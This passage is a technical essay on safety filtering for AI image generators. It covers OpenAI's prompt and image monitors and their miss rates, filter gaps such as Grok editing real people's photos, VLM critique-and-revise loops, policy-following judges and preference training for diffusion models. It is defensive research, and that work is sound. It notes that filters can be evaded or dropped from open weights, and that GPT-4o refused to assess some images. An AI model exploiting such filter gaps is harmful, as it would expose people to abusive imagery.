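If "Yes" scores one point higher than "No", $p$ is 0.73. A service that blocks everything above 0.5 would stop that picture, but one with a limit of 0.8 would show it. The violence policy targets gratuitous material such as excessive blood and extreme injury. It is much closer to the battlefield policy than anything in the 2022 checker, though what counts as gratuitous still depends on the model.

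OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are also free to download, let the developer write the whole policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the developer supplies the policy each time the model runs and can read the reasoning behind each classification. The models classify messages and chats, so they could check a request for an image but not the image itself. OpenAI first built this approach for internal use, and its image products now have a similar monitor that also accepts images as input.

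### OpenAI's sequence of checks

The current arrangement dates from March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) describes the new generator as an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT, unlike the earlier DALL-E, which was a diffusion model. The first new risk it lists is that the model can transform existing images as well as make them from text. A user can upload a photograph of a real person and ask for changes, so a filter that checks only the text prompt misses the photograph.

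OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the checks in order. Before a request reaches the generator, a language model compares it with the policy and refuses it if it breaks a rule. The previous version used ordinary classifiers for this step. The request for a battlefield with fallen soldiers should pass.

A second model then checks all text and pictures before they enter the generator. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and trained it to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. The system evaluates the prompt and any uploaded pictures together, because each can look harmless alone. For example, "Make the coat transparent" is an ordinary request about a drawing of a shop dummy, but not about a photograph of a colleague.

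After the generator makes the painting, the same monitor checks it before the user sees it. If one of the soldiers has an open wound, the monitor should block the painting. The card describes no step in which the generator revises the painting in response to feedback, so the user also loses the acceptable parts, such as the smoke and the horses.

Some review happens later, and OpenAI describes it mainly for biological weapons. Reasoning models and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and the company suspends some accounts. Newer image generators raise this concern because they can draw legible diagrams full of text. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), an expert on biological weapons examined infographics that the model had made about dangerous substances. A few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI has since checked every input and output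 against a biological safety policy written for images.

### What gets through

For the September card, OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table shows the results as percentages for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models. The last column, calculated from the others, divides the unsafe pictures shown by the total of those pictures and everything the system blocked.

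| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe and shown | Shown ÷ (blocked + shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 4.7 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 6.2 |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 22 |

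The categories differ a great deal. The system hardly ever returned a picture for sexual prompts, and almost all the protection there came from blocking. For prompts about wrongdoing, it usually returned an acceptable picture, but more unacceptable ones got through than in any other category. OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts, so I can only guess at the reason, but a picture that helps someone commit fraud may contain nothing that looks forbidden.

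The last column shows the lowest the filters' true miss rate could be, apart from labelling errors. "Blocked" covers both requests that the system refused before the generator drew anything and finished pictures that it withheld, and the card doesn't separate the two. Some of the refused requests might have led to harmless pictures. For example, the system blocked 102 of 1,000 prompts about wrongdoing and wrongly answered 29. If every block prevented an unsafe picture, there would have been 131 unsafe pictures without the filters, which missed 22% of them. If 60 of the blocks stopped requests that the generator would have handled harmlessly, there would have been only 71, and the filters missed 41%.

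The zero for extremism is also weaker evidence than it looks. All of that category's percentages are multiples of 1/39, so it may contain as few as 39 prompts. With that many, a system that lets through 5% of extremism prompts on average would still score zero about one time in seven.

On the same prompts, Images 2.0 showed a safe picture 75.2% of the time, blocked the output 23.1% of the time and showed an unsafe picture 1.64% of the time. The rise in safe pictures and the fall in blocks are statistically significant, but the fall in unsafe pictures shown is not. These figures could mean that the generator now makes fewer unsafe pictures or that the filters block fewer harmless ones.

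### Separating the generator from its filters

The April card better separates the filters' contribution from the model's own safety. OpenAI had Images 2.0 draw a picture for every adversarial prompt, and an automated grader judged each picture ten times to reach a consensus. OpenAI then recorded which unsafe pictures each filter would have caught. It did this in both instant mode and thinking mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

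| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe before any filter | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The filters reduced unsafe pictures from 22.0% of the total to 0.9% in instant mode, and from 6.7% to 0.8% in thinking mode. Users would have seen about the same share of unsafe pictures in both modes, but the reduction from the filters was much larger in instant mode.

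Thinking mode produced 70% fewer unsafe pictures than instant mode, a large reduction that doesn't depend on a filter. OpenAI credits it to "safe completions", training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. For example, if asked for a battlefield strewn with severed limbs, the model might paint the battlefield without them. This in effect revises the request before there is a picture to criticise. The two modes also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole reduction.

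The filters missed a larger share in thinking mode, 12.5% compared with 3.9%. The model had probably already handled the blatant requests, leaving the filters with the subtle ones. The prompt check's steep drop, from 77% to 48%, fits that explanation. A filter's miss rate can therefore rise because the generator has improved.

A second filter helps only if it catches unsafe pictures that the first one misses. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the unsafe pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their failures were unrelated, both checks would have missed the same 2.9%, or about 20 pictures, but they actually both missed 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. The failures overlap surprisingly little. Most of the protection still comes from the image check, since the prompt check caught only 60 pictures in instant mode and 49 in thinking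 mode that the image check would have missed.

OpenAI supplied the prompts, the filters and the grader for this test. If the grader and the safety monitor miss the same unsafe pictures, those pictures count as safe. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.9% of prompts in the April test in instant mode and 1.64% in the September one, so figures from different cards are not comparable.

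Neither test measures what ordinary users encounter, because nearly all of them ask for harmless things. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's products. Even if only one in a million were unsafe and got through, that would be 4,000 a week.

### Google's model card and an outside test

Google publishes much less about its filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), a model card from June, compares the model's picture quality with that of eight other generators in thirteen categories, with margins of error. It also lists Google's safety measures, including dataset filtering, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", but it doesn't report how often any of them work, so readers can't tell how much the filters contribute.

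The card's safety policies seem to come from Google's text models. They cover medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus but have no entry for graphic injury. The nearest entries concern encouraging violence, so the policies might allow the wound in the battlefield painting. Google has since released a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that model's card to 6 October 2026.

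Outside tests have found lower safety rates than the companies' own tests. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested two older commercial generators on T2ISafety, a public benchmark. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts and the definition of "safe" differ.

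Nano Banana Pro tended to soften a harmful prompt and draw a milder picture, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. Seedream 4.5 either blocked the request or, when a prompt got past the filters, drew something highly toxic. One would expect this from a generator that has barely learned to avoid harmful images and depends on its filters.

### Grok's edits of real people

To prevent a harm, a filter also has to be in place and have a rule that covers it. In the last days of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, users of the social network X prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs that other people had posted. Grok replied in public with pictures of women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or underwear.

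Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. X then announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. The investigations show only that the regulators think X may have broken the law. Neither a request to put someone in a bikini nor the original photograph is obscene, so a filter that checks them separately could easily pass both. OpenAI's combined check of prompts and uploads is meant to catch this kind of case.

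### What filters can and cannot do

The main practical argument for filters is that they can be changed quickly, as X's response illustrates. A company can change a filter in days, or in minutes if the filter takes its policy as text, whereas adding a rule to the generator requires more training or another edit to its weights. Filters also don't alter the images they let through, while erasing nudity with MACE or AdvUnlearn made Stable Diffusion worse at harmless prompts. The drawback of filters is that they wrongly block some people, and neither of OpenAI's cards reports how many.

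Filters are also easier to audit. OpenAI could count what each check caught in April because each one produces a separate result for every picture. Developers can also test a filter apart from any generator. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, with separate sections on its performance across demographic groups, its results in live use and its known limitations. Nothing comparable exists for an edit to a generator's weights, where researchers have to infer from the pictures what changed.

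However, the generator can still produce everything it could without the filters. In instant mode, Images 2.0 generated forbidden images for more than a fifth of the adversarial prompts, and anyone who got past both checks would have received them.

Anyone running an image generator from open weights can leave out the safety filter instead of evading it. ShieldGemma 2 is a far better filter than the 2022 safety checker, but it is just as easy to leave out. A company that releases weights can therefore count on filters only in apps whose developers choose to keep them.

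## Can a separate vision-language model supply the missing critique?

A VLM can inspect a finished image, compare it with written rules and describe what breaks them. OpenAI's monitor already judges images, but only to block them. In a critique-and-revise loop, the generator would make an image, the VLM would critique it, and the program would change something and try again until the VLM accepted the result or the program reached a limit.

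The program can change either the prompt or the picture. A new prompt works with any generator that accepts text, but it produces a different picture. Editing keeps most of the draft but needs a tool that can redraw one region. (VL-DNP falls in between, since its VLM supplies negative prompts while the picture is still forming.)

### Revising the prompt after seeing the picture

Some earlier systems, such as POSI, use a language model to reword risky prompts before the generator runs. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* that a reworded prompt can look safe and still produce a harmful picture. POSI may also reword a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture.

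In Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR), a small vision-language model (VLM) receives the user's original prompt and the latest picture. It outputs either a new prompt or a signal to keep the picture. The loop ends at that signal or after a fixed number of rounds, at most three in the experiments. The VLM can't detect that a rewording has already failed, because it doesn't receive the earlier attempts. Leaving them out means training takes much less compute, since each training example needs only one revision instead of a whole sequence.

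To build the training data, Jeon and colleagues made pictures from 3,390 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. GPT-4.1 then decided whether to keep each picture and, if not, how to reword its prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, to imitate these decisions. Their instructions to GPT-4.1 included "zero tolerance for questionable content" and listed weapons among the things to remove. In one of the examples they gave it, a gun on a table becomes a toy water gun. A critic trained this way would probably flag the muskets in the battlefield painting as well as the wound.

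The second stage was reinforcement learning. The score for a picture $i$ made in response to the original prompt $p_0$ was

$$R(p_0,i)=1-f(i)+\beta\,s(p_0,i),$$

where $f$ is the Q16 classifier's score for how inappropriate the picture is, $s$ is the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt, and $\beta$ weighs the two. The VLM earned the increase in $R$ from the old picture to the new one, or a fixed bonus of 0.3 if it kept the old one.

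With $\beta=1$, a draft with $f=0.70$ and $s=0.30$ has $R=0.60$. If a new prompt would give $f=0.20$ and $s=0.27$, $R$ would rise to 1.07. That gain of 0.47 is more than the bonus, so the VLM should revise. If a further round would give $f=0.05$ and $s=0.25$, the gain would be only 0.13, less than the bonus, so the VLM should stop. Because the VLM stops when another attempt no longer seems worthwhile, a picture that still breaks a rule slightly can pass.

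The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 300 I2P prompts that Jeon and colleagues set aside for testing. The BLIP score measures how well a picture matches the original prompt. The last column is the share of prompts for which the VLM had kept a picture.

| Method | Flagged by Q16 or NudeNet (%) | Flagged by MHSC (%) | BLIP score | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49 | 25 | – | – |
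| POSI (text only) | 24 | 13 | 0.230 | – |
| IPR, 1 round | 18 | 14 | 0.233 | 8 |
| IPR, 2 rounds | 15 | 13 | 0.219 | 12 |
| IPR, 3 rounds | 13 | 11 | 0.212 | 15 |
| IPR with a 7B VLM, 1 round | 19 | – | 0.245 | 37 |
| IPR with a 7B VLM, 3 rounds | 16 | – | 0.239 | 89 |

On Q16, IPR clearly beats POSI's text-only rewriting and improves with more rounds, but Q16 also supplied IPR's training reward. On MHSC, a classifier that IPR didn't train against, IPR does almost the same as POSI after one round and only slightly better after three. Seeing the picture probably helps, but much less than the Q16 results suggest.

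The small VLM also rewrote far too much. It kept only 8% of the original pictures, while the detectors passed 51%, so it reworded at least 43% of all prompts even though the detectors passed their pictures. The 7-billion-parameter version kept 37% at the first look and followed the users' prompts better, but was slightly less safe. One reason for showing the critic the picture was to avoid needless changes, and that seems to require a larger model.

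### Rewriting the prompt first and checking the picture afterwards

VALOR, the system described in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does most of its moderation before an image is generated. It checks the prompt for banned words, similarity to a list of unsafe phrases, and elements that are offensive only in combination, such as pole dancing and a parliament. It also analyzes the prompt's grammar to catch cases like "naked running is forbidden", which a generator may illustrate with naked runners. If any check finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt under written instructions for that type of problem.

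A safety checker then inspects the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a fixed phrase to the prompt, asking for an "artistic illustration style" with a "safe and respectful composition", and generates again. The language model receives no description of what was wrong with the picture, so VALOR has a revision step but no real critique of the image.

VALOR still works well on the usual tests. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the share of safe pictures on I2P's sexual prompts from 67.9% to 92.7%, about the same share as with RECE, which edits the model's weights. On harmless captions, VALOR's CLIP score equalled the unmodified model's, while RECE's was lower. Rewriting added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

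The checks on the prompt mainly keep harmless requests from being rewritten. In a test on culturally sensitive prompts, the full system wrongly flagged 6.5% of harmless prompts and produced safe pictures 96.8% of the time. A version that rewrote every prompt, including the harmless ones, produced safe pictures 97.3% of the time.

### Editing only the offending region

*REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) repairs the finished picture without changing the prompt. Its vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the picture and a policy written as a prompt. For each violation, it returns descriptions of the offending item and a safe replacement, the words that differ between the two descriptions, and a box around the item.

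LOCATEdit, an existing editing program, then uses cross-attention to find the parts of the picture that match those words. On its own, it often changes too much. When asked to clothe a naked woman, it also altered the clothed man beside her. ReVision therefore allows changes only where LOCATEdit's selection overlaps with the VLM's box.

ReVision blocks edits outside the box, which lowered the visual difference there (LPIPS) from 0.166 to 0.058 on pictures with several people or objects. That improvement is close to automatic, because the measure covers only the area where edits are blocked. It doesn't show how much harmless content inside the box changed.

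A test with 35 students gives better evidence that the edits work. They recognised the prohibited content in 96% of judgements on original pictures and 15% on edited ones, or 10% ignoring vague answers such as "superhero". The students saw only 18 original and 18 edited pictures, and never both versions of the same picture.

ReVision can repair only what the VLM finds. On 800 test pictures, Gemini found the intended violation 88% of the time overall and 93% for violence and weapons. These figures account for missed violations but not false alarms. They also assume that the generator followed the prompt, which it sometimes didn't. GPT-4o refused to assess 41 pictures, 40 of which were meant to show public figures, so a VLM's own safety training can prevent it from providing a critique.

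### The battlefield painting in the loop

Suppose the service gives its VLM the battlefield policy, and the VLM reports that the soldier at the lower left of the oil painting has an open wound on his thigh.

If the program revises the prompt, it has to describe what should replace the wounds, perhaps "fallen soldiers lying as if asleep, in intact uniforms". It shouldn't just add "no wounds", because many text encoders handle negation badly. The generator then produces a new battlefield with different soldiers and horses, and one of them may have a new wound. Reusing the original noise would preserve some of the layout, but the new words can still change any part of the picture.

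An edit would keep the composition. The VLM would draw a box around the thigh and propose replacing it with a muddy trouser leg. This is much closer to what a human editor would do, but blood on the grass outside the box would remain unless the VLM reported it separately. ReVision also edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly light model, so the brushwork of the repaired leg may not match the rest of the image. Singh and colleagues' violence category centres on weapons, so their results don't show how well the method repairs injuries.

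### How good does the critic have to be?

A critique loop can be useful even if the program simply redraws each rejected image until the critic accepts one. Suppose 40% of a generator's battlefield paintings show an open wound, and the critic catches 90% of these while wrongly rejecting 10% of the acceptable paintings. The critic then correctly accepts 54% of all drafts and wrongly accepts 4%, so only 7% of accepted paintings contain a wound, and it takes an average of 1.7 drafts to get one accepted. If the critic catches only half the wounds, 27% of accepted paintings contain one, however many rounds the program allows.

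Jeon and colleagues didn't compare IPR with plain redrawing, so it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from better prompts. The calculation also shows how much depends on the critic's accuracy.

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025, a different group from TICoE's) is one of the larger tests of that accuracy. Its taxonomy divides three domains into 12 tasks and 44 categories. The toxicity domain covers sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images. Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. Fairness covers gender, age and race. The team collected about 70,000 prompts and 68,000 real and generated images. Two people labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements.

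Fairness doesn't fit into a critique-and-revise loop, because it depends on the whole set of pictures, and a critic that receives one picture at a time can't detect an imbalance across the set. T2ISafety measures fairness over many pictures as $1-H(P)/\log n$, where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the observed shares and $n$ is the number of groups. If 90% of the pictures for "a person who is attractive" show women and 10% show men, the score is 0.53. An even split would score 0.

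For toxicity and privacy, Li and colleagues trained a judge called ImageGuard on the labelled images. They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged images that are really unsafe) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe images that the judge flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A judge that flags 80 of 100 unsafe images along with 80 harmless ones has $P=0.5$, $R=0.8$ and $F_1=0.62$.

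| Judge | Toxicity | Privacy | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGuard | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The first two columns come from Li and colleagues' own test images, for which a judge also had to name the right category from their taxonomy. ImageGuard had trained on that taxonomy, which gave it a large advantage. On UnsafeBench, an outside test that doesn't require the category, its lead over GPT-4o fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Nearly all of ImageGuard's improvement over its base model came from the labelled data, and changes to the architecture added only 0.02. The general models date from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

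Other specialised judges had the same weakness. MHSC, the second classifier in the IPR tests, scored 0.94 on its own benchmark but 0.50 on UnsafeBench. So neither column of detections in the IPR table is very trustworthy.

### Does the critic follow the policy?

A critic in a loop has to apply the service's rules, which may differ from the rules in its training data. Piao, Yan and colleagues tested this ability with about sixty pairs of pictures (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). An image editor turned each unsafe picture into a nearly identical safe one, for instance by changing a weapon into a camera. People labelled every picture under five written policies, from one that allows everything to one that prohibits kissing.

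QwenGuard-7B, a judge trained on LlavaGuard's data, scored 84.6 out of 100 on LlavaGuard's benchmark but 32.8 on this one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without that safety training, scored 48.7, and the best of Piao and colleagues' own models reached only 49.4. Training on one policy seems to have made QwenGuard worse at following others. It flagged a museum photograph of a revolver under a policy that explicitly allowed historical displays of guns. A battlefield policy needs the same kind of exception.

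Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested newer models more directly. They paired each of 265 images with several policies, so that nearly every image should be allowed under some policies and blocked under others. Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only when the judge is right under both of two policies that require opposite answers for the same image. Random guessing would score about 25 out of 100.

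| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0 | – |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 4.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 4.5 |

A judge that scores well below 25 usually gives the same answer regardless of the policy. ShieldGemma 2 accepts a written policy, but the policy made almost no difference to its answers in this test. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did much better, though each still failed about half of the pairs. Their makers have since released newer models, which may do better.

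Most of PolicyShiftGuard's advantage comes from ordinary training on images paired with written policies. Song and colleagues shuffled the policies' order and labels so that the model had to read them. This training raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, from 20.6 for the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to 72.9.

A second stage of training, on matched pairs, raised it to 76.9. On unfamiliar policies the Policy Shift Score rose from 57.5 to 70.4, but on familiar ones it fell from 83.1 to 73.8. In each pair, the image stays the same while one policy blocks it ($q^+$) and the other allows it ($q^-$). The training adds a penalty of

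$$\max\big(0,\;m-[\,s(q^+)-s(q^-)\,]\big),$$

where $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe" and $m$ is the gap it should reach. With $m=1$ and scores of 2.0 and 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. A model that reacts to blood and ignores the policy gives both the same score and pays the full penalty of 1. Without this term, the second stage lowered the average F1 score to 59.2 instead of raising it.

Song and colleagues had three VLMs record facts about each image, such as "real weapon" or "medical context", then applied each policy as a fixed rule to produce the correct labels. This makes the labels consistent, but it favours policies that can be written as a checklist. On policies that PolicyShiftGuard was not trained on, it was also less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash (70% versus 78%).

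### What the separation costs

PolicyShiftGuard, the judge that follows policies best, outputs only "false", or "true" and a category, usually within five tokens. That is enough to block the battlefield painting but not to repair it, because the output doesn't identify which soldier has the wound. When Song and colleagues trained the 7B model to write out its reasoning first, its F1 score dropped from 76.9 to 64.6. *SafeVision* (2025) lets the developer choose between a label alone and a label with an explanation, and a revision loop would need the explanation.

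Even when the criticism is precise, the program must turn "the soldier at the lower left has an open wound on his thigh" into a description of a different painting for the generator. The generator doesn't receive the rule, the reason or its own draft, and it may render the new description incorrectly. The falling BLIP scores over three rounds of IPR suggest that repeated rewording also moves the picture away from what the user wanted. Regional editing avoids much of this, but the editor still gets only a short description and a box.

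Each new prompt also requires another full generation. In Zhao and colleagues' timings, Stable Diffusion 3.5 took about 36 seconds per picture, so a draft and three revisions would take at least 142 seconds, not counting the critic's time. ReVision's edits take one or two seconds per item, but Gemini's judgement takes about seven. A locally run Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 1.6 seconds but found slightly fewer violations.

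### Is there a constitution for images?

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) presents an image critic called CLUE ("Constitutional MLLM Judge"; MLLM is another term for VLM). CLUE checks an image against every rule in a written safety constitution, one rule at a time. This is more thorough than Constitutional AI, which draws a single principle at random for each revision. Vague rules, such as a ban on "sexual images", make the judgements less reliable, according to the paper, so the constitution has to be more specific than the principles that work for a chatbot.

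However, CLUE is a judge intended to replace human labelling, and none of the three revision systems described here uses a constitution as CLUE does. IPR's critic learned its standards from GPT-4.1's decisions and receives no policy with the picture. VALOR gives written rules to a language model that does not receive the picture. ReVision comes closest, because its VLM reads a policy and its criticism leads to a repair, but its tests cover only five broad categories. Connecting a critic like CLUE to an editor like ReVision's looks feasible. It is less certain that the critic would apply a long policy correctly, since Song and colleagues tested only short, structured policies in English.

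## Can a critic's judgements be trained into the generator?

A revision loop has to run its critic on every picture, and each rejected draft requires another generation. Constitutional AI's second stage avoids this for chatbots by training the assistant on a feedback model's choices, after which the assistant no longer needs that model. For an image generator, a critic could compare two paintings of the battlefield, one with an open wound and one without. The critic would choose the second, and training would make the generator more likely to produce pictures like it. This training is difficult because it is hard to calculate how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given picture.

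### From probabilities to denoising errors

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for language models, learns directly from pairs of outputs, one preferred (the winner) and one rejected (the loser), without a separate preference model. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both changes measured against a frozen copy of the original model (the reference).

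The probability of a language model's answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the model already computes. Diffusion models have no usable equivalent, as *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, countless sequences of noisy latent images can lead to the same final image, and that image's probability is the total over all of them.

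*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) credits the standard solution, Diffusion-DPO, to Wallace and colleagues. It compares routes instead of pictures, because the probability of one route is just a product of step probabilities. Following whole routes would still be expensive, but the loss function is convex, so the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this rule, Jensen's inequality, gives an upper bound that training can reduce one randomly chosen step at a time. The noisy image for that step comes from adding noise to the finished picture, as in ordinary training. (A variant called D3PO uses the model's own sampling steps instead, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).)

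Each denoising step samples from a normal distribution whose mean is set by the network's noise estimate. A better estimate makes the step back towards the picture more probable. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the step's log-probability relative to the reference model is, up to a constant factor, the difference between the two models' denoising errors.

Let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be noisy versions of the safe and the unsafe painting, $\epsilon^+$ and $\epsilon^-$ the noise in each, and $c$ the encoded prompt. The network in training estimates the noise as $e$ and the frozen reference as $e_{\text{ref}}$. Then

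$$d^{+}=\|\epsilon^{+}-e(x^{+},c)\|^2-\|\epsilon^{+}-e_{\text{ref}}(x^{+},c)\|^2$$

is negative if the network has become better than the reference at denoising the safe painting. The same formula with minus signs gives $d^-$ for the unsafe one. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d^{-}-d^{+})\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\beta$ sets how strongly small differences count.

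At the start the two networks are identical, so both differences are zero, $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the reference's error is 0.1000 on each painting and, after some training, the new network's is 0.0999 on the safe one and 0.1001 on the unsafe one. With $\beta=5000$, a common setting, the bracket is $5000\times0.0002=1$, so $\sigma(1)=0.73$ and the loss falls to 0.31.

Errors of 0.1003 and 0.1005 would give exactly the same loss, although the network would then be worse at both paintings. Fu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap between winner and loser widened as intended, but both errors rose and the pictures deteriorated. Their remedy shrinks the loser's share of each update. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two errors, the winner's error does not rise, to a first approximation, as long as the loser's weight $\lambda$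 satisfies

$$\lambda\le\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

whenever the two gradients point partly the same way. With $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the limit is one half. At full weight the update moves along $(1,1)$, which makes the winner worse. At half weight it moves along $(0,0.5)$, which leaves the winner alone. To save computing, the program takes these gradients at the network's output instead of its weights, so the guarantee is looser in practice.

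Pairs that differ only in the wound would express the battlefield policy most precisely, but they may be risky to train on. *DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on video generators, shows that when the preferred and rejected samples share most of their pixels, training a model away from the rejected sample can make it unlearn the real content that both contain.

### AlignGuard

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied Diffusion-DPO to safety in *AlignGuard*, which ICCV 2025 lists under its original name, *SafetyDPO*. They had no suitable image pairs, so they built CoProV2, starting from 723 unsafe concepts in the same seven categories as I2P. A language model wrote unsafe captions for each concept, then rewrote each caption without the unsafe part. The researchers generated images from both versions with the model they wanted to train. This gave 23,690 pairs, of which they used 15,690 for training.

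These pictures were labelled safe or unsafe by their captions, and no critic checked the pictures themselves. Q16 and NudeNet flag only about half of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates from the unsafe captions. The detectors miss some harmful pictures, but many of the pairs probably contrast two acceptable ones.

The instructions to the language model are therefore the nearest thing to a policy, and *AlignGuard*'s supplement (2025) prints them. One example of a caption that counts as unsafe describes a silver gun gleaming on a table. The rewriting instruction calls for "a very positive statement", which may even be the opposite of the original. A caption about wounded soldiers could become one about a homecoming parade, and training on that pair would teach the generator to avoid depicting war as well as wounds.

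Each pair of safe and unsafe pictures enters the loss twice. The first term uses the unsafe caption as the prompt and favours the safe picture. That alone would teach the generator to disregard prompts, so a second term uses the safe caption and favours the same picture. Dropping the second term raised the share of unsafe pictures from 7% to 16% and lowered the CLIP score. Replacing the safe picture with an image version of a chatbot's refusal also worked less well. The share of unsafe output was 21% when the favoured picture was plain black, and 16% when it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign pasted over it.

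Training on each category separately worked better than training on all of them at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a separate LoRA, or "expert", for each of seven categories, then merged them. The merging program runs 100 unsafe prompts through every expert and records which expert responds most strongly at each neuron. The merged LoRA takes each neuron from the expert that responded most strongly there most often. With the merged LoRA, 4% to 9% of pictures in each category were unsafe, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on everything.

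The table gives the percentage of unsafe pictures on three sets of prompts, then FID and CLIP score on harmless captions, all for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 51 | 36 | 52 | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| SLD | 27 | 19 | 30 | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| ESD | 22 | 25 | 21 | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33 | 30 | 38 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
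| AlignGuard | 7 | 11 | 16 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

AlignGuard is the safest method here and has little downside by these measures. Volunteers agreed in a small study with 23 participants and 70 prompts. The comparison is somewhat uneven because AlignGuard trained on all 723 concepts, while the older methods received only the seven category names. The older methods got the shorter list because UCE could hardly draw anything when given all 723 concepts. It produced just 2% unsafe pictures on CoProV2, but its CLIP score fell to 3.1.

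*Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds on the same idea by adding an explicit safety cost to the preference training.

### Learning from the generator's own attempts

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which may not match the mistakes the generator makes later in training. In online reinforcement learning, the generator produces new pictures throughout training and a reward function scores them. Lamba and colleagues describe the denoising process as a sequence of decisions with a single reward at the end. With only one reward, it is hard to know which steps caused a wound to appear in the picture.

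*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to flow-matching models. These models normally have no randomness after the initial noise, but reinforcement learning needs random variation to find better pictures. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of noisy images the same. The added noise also lets the program calculate a probability for each step.

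For each prompt, the model draws a group of pictures, and the program compares every reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

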